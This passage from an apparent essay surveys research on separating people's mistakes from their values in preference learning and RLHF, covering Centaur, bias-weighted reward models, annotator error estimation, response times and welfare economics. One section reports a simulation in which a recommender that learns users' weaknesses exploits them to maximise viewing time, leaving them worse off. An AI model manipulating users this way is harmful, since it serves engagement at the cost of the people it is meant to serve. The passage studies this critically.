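With enough data, a system can learn to predict people's choices without an explicit theory of how they plan. The largest attempt so far is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. The transcripts usually include the instructions, what the person saw and chose, and what happened next.

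They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices. Only the words that recorded a choice counted towards the training objective, so the model learned to predict what people did rather than to write instructions.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had left out of training. It predicted choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments for which they had such a model. On average, Centaur assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric means, calculated from the average losses.) Centaur also beat the available alternatives when the researchers changed the story around a task, added a third option to a two-option task, or gave it logic problems,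 which they had kept out of the training data.

This is impressive as a model of behaviour, but Centaur learns only a policy and doesn't separate it into values and mistakes. A perfect version would predict a 70 per cent chance of cake for the woman who picks cake 70 per cent of the time, whether she likes it or can't resist it.

Psychologists have made a similar criticism. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. A theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall over time, but Centaur could probably learn that pattern as easily as the real one if it were in the data. Orr and colleagues add that calling behaviour "boundedly rational" means something only if one specifies the bounds. Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist,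 told The New York Times (2025) that prediction here is "a red herring". Marcel Binz, who led the project, agreed that Centaur doesn't yet provide a new theory of the mind.

A theory of the mind and an error model are different, but they require some of the same information. To identify a mistake, a system has to know what the person was trying to do. In Centaur's data, that information is mostly in the instructions, which explain the task and often how to earn points.

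Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs the task description. They took the four tasks on which it did best and replaced the instructions with an order to always press J. A model that followed this order would have predicted J every time. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. It also outperformed them on all four without any instructions, and on two when given only the person's earlier choices.

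Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate their choices. That conclusion may be a little strong. Centaur predicted significantly better with the real instructions than without them, and the transcripts often mention points, which could reveal the goal. But the results show that a model can predict people well in these tasks even when its input doesn't state what they want.

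Researchers can still use Centaur to help find explanations. Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the explanation that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. In those cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies produced a simple formula that fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

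A formula like this is closer to an error model, because researchers can compare it with the best way to combine the ratings and see where people fall short. This requires a standard for what is best. In many of the 160 experiments, the points provide one, at least if participants cared about them. The data behind Centaur might therefore be useful for Shah and colleagues' first method, which learns a planner from tasks with known rewards. It is much less clear that a planner learned from games with points would apply to decisions about careers or relationships.

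### Giving less weight to answers that look biased

A language model may already know enough about common biases to recognise some of them. Horter and colleagues use this knowledge in RLHF. For each comparison, a language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the person's answer reflects a cognitive bias. The system then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k determines how sharply β falls around it. In their larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. This gives a β of 0.95 when D is 30 per cent, 0.5 when it is 40 per cent, and 0.05 when it is 50 per cent. The system therefore comes close to keeping answers that the judge trusts and throwing away the rest.

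The Linda problem elicits one such bias. People read that Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and then say which is more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which can't be more probable because it also requires her to be a bank teller. If an annotator picks the second answer, the judge should give it a high D. If the annotator picks the first, she has avoided the error, and her answer should count in full.

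The main test used a public set of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, each question with a correct answer and a biased one. Horter and colleagues simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to fine-tune the small language model Mistral 7B, and measured how often the fine-tuned model gave the correct answer.

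With the adjusted β, the model was right 67.6 per cent of the time. With any fixed β they tried, or a random one, it was right only about 1.7 per cent of the time. The language model without any of this training scored 42.4 per cent. The method's advantage depended on how biased the labels were:

| Biased labels for each correct one | Fixed β of 1 | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
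| 5 | 2% | 54% |

Fixed values of β fail because lowering β for every answer leaves the biased answers in the majority, and so does lowering it for every answer to a question that tends to provoke a bias. On a smaller set of questions, Horter and colleagues tried a version of the system that considered only the question, and it was right 9.4 per cent of the time, about the same as with a fixed β. A version that considered the chosen answer was right 54.6 per cent of the time. With three biased answers for each correct one, the correct answer wins only if it has more than about three times the weight of each biased one.

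This also means that the method is better thought of as a filter than as a Boltzmann model with a variable β. Suppose the correct answer is better by 2, and β is 1 if the person picks it but 0 if she picks the biased one. The formula gives the first choice a probability of 88 per cent and the second 50 per cent, which add up to more than 100. A true error model would include a pull towards the biased answer, and could learn from both kinds of answer.

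The filter works well only when the judge can tell which answers are biased. For the 21 biases that the judge identified correctly more than 85 per cent of the time, adjusting β raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points. For the four on which it was right less than 55 per cent of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases for which the judge was systematically wrong about which answer was biased, and reversed its scores for those. They chose the values of k and θ that best separated correct from biased answers in a further set of questions.

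These results show that a system can remove errors it recognises, even when they make up most of the data. But no person gave any of the labels, and the datasets fixed the right answers in advance. Real annotators' errors might look less like textbook examples, and often nobody knows the right answer. If an annotator prefers the longer of two replies, for example, the judge would have to decide how much of that preference was bias, and the method would replace the annotator's opinion with the judge's. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism. They defend the method by saying they apply it only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally.

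### The danger of learning biases first

A system that knows someone's biases can correct for them, but it can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that it is therefore safer for a system to learn people's values before it learns their biases.

They simulated a recommendation system that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and wants her to watch it to the end. Five numbers describe how well a video suits her preferences, such as its genre and story. Another five describe how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on her. If the distances between the video and the user on these two sets of numbers are Δ_R and Δ_p, then

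P(she watches it all) = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

value to her of watching = 10 − 100 × Δ_R²

A value of 0 means the video is as good as whatever she would have done instead. The tricks affect whether she watches but not how much she benefits.

Suppose one video suits her well but has tricks that don't affect her much, with Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.6. She will finish it 52 per cent of the time, and watching it is worth 5 to her. Another suits her less but has very effective tricks, with Δ_R² = 0.2 and Δ_p² = 0.1. She will finish that one 74 per cent of the time, so a system designed to keep her watching will choose it, even though watching it is worth −10 to her.

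In the simulation, users finished about 77 per cent of the videos chosen by a system with accurate information about both their preferences and their weaknesses, but it left them worse off by about 2.4 a day on average. When a system always picked the video they would like best, users finished only 46 per cent of its videos but were better off by about 3 a day.

The other systems had to learn the missing information from what users watched. The system that started with only users' preferences did the least harm, but became more harmful as it learned their weaknesses. Starting with only the weaknesses did the most harm at first, and the harm fell as the system learned what people liked. Both systems gradually approached the behaviour of the one with full information, so the order in which they learned affected users only for a while.

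This simulation illustrates the argument more than it tests it, because Gorman and Armstrong assumed that tricks have no value to users and that matching their preferences does. The harm also came from the systems' goals. A system whose goal was to benefit users could have complete information about their weaknesses without harming them. But a system that is still learning people's values doesn't yet have the right goal, and may have a poor substitute such as viewing time.

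Gorman and Armstrong's advice is hard to put into practice because, as they assume, someone who knows a person's behaviour and biases can work out the person's values. That makes learning the biases first an obvious approach, and Shah and colleagues' first method does this. Gorman and Armstrong would prefer to teach a system about values directly, using examples that people label based on their own assumptions about what others want. Whether the system learns biases or values first matters most when it is already choosing what people see while it learns about them. A reward model that learns from a fixed set of answers can't exploit anyone's biases until developers use it to train or run something that interacts with people.

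## What extra evidence or assumptions can separate mistakes from values?

A system can't separate a person's mistakes from her values using her choices alone, but designers can add evidence or assumptions. Besides calibrating β on known rewards, they can compare several people's answers, measure how long people take to answer, decide which choices to count as mistakes, or change how people answer. Each of these methods still needs an assumption that the data can't confirm.

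### Comparing several people's answers

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rate even when nobody knows the right answers. The paper deals with errors in patient records.

Suppose three people answer the same yes/no questions, and the right answer is "yes" half the time. They are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of the time. The first and third agree 66 per cent of the time, and the second and third 62 per cent.

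These three rates are enough to recover the accuracies. Write e for a person's edge over a coin toss, which is 2 × accuracy − 1. For any two people,

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = e₁ × e₂

The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The first person's edge appears in the first two, so e₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Then e₁ is 0.8, an accuracy of 90 per cent, and the other two accuracies can be calculated the same way. Two people wouldn't be enough, because a 74 per cent agreement rate also fits two people who are each right about 85 per cent of the time.

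With more people and more possible answers, the EM algorithm does the same job. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority answer to each question, and uses that guess to estimate each person's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

However, the square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8, so accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent would produce the same agreement rates, with every "yes" and "no" swapped. Negating both the planner and the reward function creates the same ambiguity. The usual solution is to assume that people are right more often than wrong.

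The assumption of independent errors is riskier. If the second and third people read the same misleading website, they might agree 80 per cent of the time instead of 62. The calculation would then put the three accuracies at 75, 97 and 82 per cent, so the most accurate person would look like the least accurate. The agreement rates wouldn't reveal the error, because three accuracies can fit these three rates perfectly. A fourth person would help, because four accuracies usually can't fit six agreement rates if some errors are linked.

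Asking more people does not reveal an error that everyone shares. Suppose three people all judge claims by how convincing they sound, and this gives the right answer for only 80 per cent of claims. The three pairs of people could agree 74, 66 and 62 per cent of the time. From these rates, the method would estimate that the first person is right 90 per cent of the time, but that would be her accuracy about which claims sound convincing. She would be only 74 per cent accurate about which are true.

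The method also assumes that each question has one right answer for everybody. If the question is which dessert is better, a person with unusual tastes will look unreliable. Designers could avoid this by comparing the same person's answers on different days to see how much they vary. But this comparison would not reveal a habit that affects the person's answers every day, because all the answers would share the same error.

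### How long people take to answer

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show in *Time Will Tell* that response times can therefore replace some of the assumptions about noise needed to infer preferences from choices alone.

Without assumptions about someone's errors, we can't tell which of two options she prefers from how often she chooses each. Suppose option A looks better to her by 3 on 40 per cent of occasions, and option B looks better by 1 on the other 60 per cent. She usually picks B, but on average A looks better by 0.6. If her errors average out to zero, she values A more. The Boltzmann model rules this case out by assuming that an error of any given size is equally likely to favour A or B.

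Lopsided noise can arise naturally. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, someone chooses between a guaranteed payment of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of winning 20, and her attitude to risk varies between occasions. She takes the guaranteed payment 60 per cent of the time, although the lottery has a slightly higher average utility for her.

Their main theorem uses the speed of each choice. Let p be the share of occasions on which she picks A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of her A choices and B choices that she makes within time t. If

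p × F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_B(t) for every t

then she values A at least as much as B, whatever the shape of the noise. In other words, she must have picked A at least as often as B by any deadline one could set. The proof has three steps:

1. Assume that she decides faster when the difference between the options looks larger, and that this relationship is the same whichever option looks better. Then picking A within time t means that A looked better by at least some amount v.
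2. Each deadline corresponds to a different v. So the condition means that, for every v, A is at least as likely to look better by v or more as B is.
3. The average amount by which A looks better is the integral of the first probability over all v, minus the integral of the second. This can't be negative.

The analyst doesn't need to know how her reaction speed depends on the size of the difference. In the lottery example, she chose the lottery more often among her fastest choices but the certain payment more often overall. The condition therefore holds for neither option, and the analyst would draw no conclusion instead of the wrong one.

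In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) generalise the theorem and report that slightly more than 60 per cent of the noisy choices in one dataset met the condition. With unlimited data, choices produced by the Boltzmann model would always meet it, so the rest may reflect small samples or noise that the standard models don't allow for.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two options that a person has never compared. Suppose she usually picks crisps over an apple, and usually picks chocolate over an apple. The strength of each preference can be measured by the time within which she picks the snack on half of all occasions. If that time is shorter for chocolate, she should prefer chocolate to crisps.

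This method correctly predicted 81 per cent of new choices between snacks. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then tested it on two sets of choices between gambles in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*. It correctly predicted 76 per cent of new choices in the first set, where no standard method exceeded 60 per cent, and 72 per cent in the second, where none exceeded 59 per cent. Its advantage disappeared when they tried to predict exact choice frequencies, which required assuming that the noise has the same shape for every pair of options.

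### Careless people and strong preferences

Response times may also help to separate a careless person from an indifferent one, which choices alone can't do. Psychologists often describe a decision with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one option. If the threshold is constant, the chance of choosing A has the same logistic form as in the Bradley–Terry model, but the model also predicts that

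strength of preference = threshold × (share of A − share of B) / average time

Suppose two women both choose A 73 per cent of the time, but one takes a quarter as long as the other. According to the model, the faster woman's preference is twice as strong, and she needs half as much evidence to decide. This calculation assumes that both women accumulate evidence equally noisily and that a given difference in value affects them equally, so comparing their preferences still depends on assumptions about how alike they are.

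Machine learning researchers have started to use response times in this way. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applies a simplified drift-diffusion model to a system that chooses which comparisons to show a person in order to learn her preferences. Response times add the most information when preferences are strong. For example, someone who picks A 99 per cent of the time and someone who picks it 99.9 per cent of the time will probably both pick it in all of ten trials. If they need the same amount of evidence before choosing, the second will take about a third less time.

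*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the idea to neural network reward models. Its training method keeps small errors in the model of response times from biasing the learned rewards. *ResponseRank* (2025) also treats a faster answer as a sign of a stronger preference.

Large errors are still a problem, because many things affect how long people take to answer. Benkert and colleagues discuss a classic example in which someone chooses between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. She will answer immediately because the question is easy, even though she hardly cares about the dollar. In RLHF, labellers may take longer over a comparison just because the replies are longer. Some people are also slower in general. A system can correct for this by timing them on a simple question first, but that doesn't help if a particular question confuses some people more than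 others.

### Response times and bias

The theorem in *Time Will Tell* separates preferences from noise but not from bias, because it treats a person's average impression as what she values. If formatting always makes X look better to a woman who prefers Y, she may choose X often and quickly. Her response times would then wrongly suggest that she prefers X.

Extra evidence or assumptions can help separate mistakes from values if researchers can reverse the bias. Benkert and colleagues consider a choice between two defaults, each pulling people towards a different option. They assume the two defaults would pull an indifferent person equally strongly in opposite directions.

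Suppose 80 per cent of people choose A when A is the default, and 60 per cent choose B when B is the default. An indifferent person would accept either default after the same amount of time, t. Anyone who accepts a default faster than this must prefer it. Nobody knows t in advance, but everyone who isn't indifferent prefers A or B, so t is the time by which the shares of people who have accepted each default add up to 100 per cent. If those shares are 55 per cent for A and 45 per cent for B, most people prefer A.

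Benkert and colleagues tested their method on an experiment that also had a neutral version of the question. Their estimate was very close to the choices people made in the neutral version, and more accurate than other methods' estimates. But they had to know which features of the question were distortions. If a default reassures people because they take it as an expert's recommendation, some of its effect may come from a good reason to accept it rather than from a distortion.

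### Which choices count as mistakes?

Economists have long faced a version of this problem, because they use people's choices to judge which policies make them better off. The traditional approach assumes "100 percent rationality", as Kőszegi and Rabin write in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*. They argue that, with some extra assumptions, choices can reveal both what people want and the mistakes they make.

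Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads three times, and a woman would rather win $10 if the next toss is tails than $11 if it is heads. If she cares only about the money, she must think that tails has a probability above 52 per cent, which is a mistake. An agent could then allow for the same false belief when interpreting her other bets. But the agent has to assume that she doesn't enjoy betting on tails for its own sake.

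Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options without deciding what a person really wants. They call one option unambiguously chosen over another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They prove that no other criterion ranks more options without sometimes overruling a choice. Bernheim explains in later work that this defines welfare directly in terms of choice instead of an underlying objective, which avoids errors in inferring a hidden reward function.

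But the criterion often gives no ranking. For example, it can't rank cake and fruit for someone who picks cake 70 per cent of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, every option has some chance of being chosen, so with enough data the criterion would rank no options.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow refinements that leave some choices out. If a camera showed that a shopper never looked at the cheaper packet of peanuts, it would be reasonable to ignore the fact that she didn't buy it. This uses evidence about how she made the choice, but someone still has to decide what evidence disqualifies a choice.

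Even a choice without mistakes may be a poor guide for an agent acting on someone's behalf. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* points out that people may care about the experience of choosing, for example because of guilt, pride or anxiety about responsibility. Someone might take the smaller slice of cake to avoid feeling greedy, but be delighted if a host gave her the larger one, so an agent that copied her choice would serve her the smaller slice when she would rather be given the larger.

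### Asking people when they were wrong

Letting people identify their own mistakes seems less presumptuous. An agent could show a woman her earlier choice and ask if she still agrees with it. This helps if she makes different errors when she reflects than when she chooses. For instance, she may notice on reflection that she picked a reply only because it was longer.

But a change of mind doesn't prove that either choice was a mistake. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* studies people who state a preference in advance and then again after learning more. If people have a favourite option and like others less the further they are from it, their choices prove that their preferences are inconsistent over time only if, for some pair of options, the later ranking is always the reverse of the earlier one. Experiments rarely find such a pattern.

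Suppose a woman orders fruit a week in advance but switches to cake 70 per cent of the time. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may not know in advance how hungry she will be. If she prefers cake by 1 on 70 per cent of days and fruit by 3 on the rest, ordering fruit is better on average by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2, and switching is better on the days when she wants cake. This second explanation would fail only if she switched every time.

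A system could ask her why she switched, but it would also need an error model to interpret her explanation. An earlier commitment not to switch would be more informative, for example if she had paid to make switching impossible. Someone who expected only to learn something useful would have no reason to pay for this.

### The charge of paternalism

Treating a choice as a mistake risks imposing your own values on the person who made it. In *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, Rees-Jones (2024) says researchers increasingly model people's welfare together with the forces that lead them to unwise decisions. Some of these forces are false beliefs, but others are preferences that the researchers judge to be irrelevant to welfare. For example, a preference for expensive brands could come from a mistaken belief about quality, or it could be a taste the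 person is entitled to.

Bernheim and Rangel note that the economist Robert Sugden goes further and rejects choice as a foundation for welfare. He thinks people benefit from having opportunities, whether or not they have consistent preferences about how to use them. On this view, an agent should offer people good options instead of working out which one they would choose if they never made mistakes.

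One reply is that correcting a belief is less paternalistic than correcting a desire. If a woman sets off for a café that has closed, telling her so helps her by her own standards. This reply covers many mistakes, but not temptation or impatience, where a person may know all the relevant facts.

Another reply is that refusing to identify mistakes isn't neutral. A form must have some default or require everyone to choose, and if people choose differently under different defaults, its designers can't respect both sets of choices. Likewise, developers who train a reward model as if labellers' answers contained no mistakes have made a judgement about human error, even if they didn't intend to, and the model will reward confident falsehoods that labellers fail to notice.

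The strongest objection is to overruling people, but an agent that suspects a mistake can tell the person instead. For example, it can point out a cheaper packet of peanuts and let the shopper decide. This is harder in RLHF, where developers train on thousands of labellers' answers and nobody discusses them with the labellers afterwards. Developers can at least check what evidence a labeller missed and show it to them before recording their answer.

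### Changing people to fit the model

Designers can try to make people's answers fit the error model instead of making the model more realistic. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the delivery game from earlier research on partial return and regret. People again knew the rewards and compared short clips of driving.

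The researchers tried three interventions. They showed people each clip's partial return or regret, taught people to calculate one of these and judge by it, or only changed the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgements by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgements by regret. The table gives the share of answers that an error-free version of each model predicted correctly:

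| Intervention | Partial return: without | Partial return: with | Regret: without | Regret: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | 49% | 75% | 56% | 76% |
| Train people | 54% | 76% | 69% | 75% |
| Train them on one game, test on another | 60% | 86% | 73% | 73% |
| Change the question | 55% | 65% | 70% | 69% |

Training people and showing them the numbers both had large effects. Changing the question had a smaller effect and worked only for partial return, perhaps because people already tended to judge by regret. When the test used a new game, people trained to judge by regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained to judge by partial return. The researchers suspect that the regret group was tired.

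Each group in the first experiment had about 40 people, but groups in the other experiments had only nine or ten. The researchers counted each answer as separate evidence in their significance tests, although each person gave about 50 answers, so the results are probably less certain than the tests indicate.

In most of the experiments, the interventions also made reward functions learned from the answers more likely to lead to nearly optimal driving. However, when people were trained to judge by partial return and tested on the same game, their answers fitted the model much better but the learned rewards were worse.

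The researchers attribute this partly to the choice of clips. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change which clip has the higher partial return. But it can change whether the van should finish quickly or drive around forever. Comparisons in which one clip ends early can reveal the constant, and the learned rewards improved when the researchers added 50 such artificial comparisons. So even answers that fit the error model well may lack the information needed to infer the right values.

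### Revealing preferences or altering them?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. This is plausible in their experiments because they had told every participant what each outcome was worth. Asking which clip had the better immediate outcomes could therefore change how participants answered without changing what they valued.

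However, the people trained to judge by partial return didn't fully accept the rule. When asked how often they agreed with it, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), they averaged 4.2, compared with 6.3 for those trained to judge by regret. Many of them were therefore giving answers they disagreed with. This does no harm if the system is designed to treat the answers as reports of partial return, but calling them preferences would be misleading.

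The distinction is harder to maintain when people judge by their own values. If a developer trains labellers to prefer short, cautious replies, the labellers may become better at reporting something they already cared about, or they may adopt the developer's taste. Their answers would become more consistent either way. The experiments can't show which would happen, because participants in the delivery game weren't judging by their own values.

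One check would be to ask people to judge some comparisons by partial return and others by regret. If both sets of answers implied the same reward function, the instructions would be more likely to have changed only how people expressed their values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several such datasets for a different reason, that they contain different information. For example, someone judging by partial return would rate winning a lottery above losing it, while someone judging by regret would consider buying the ticket a mistake in either case.
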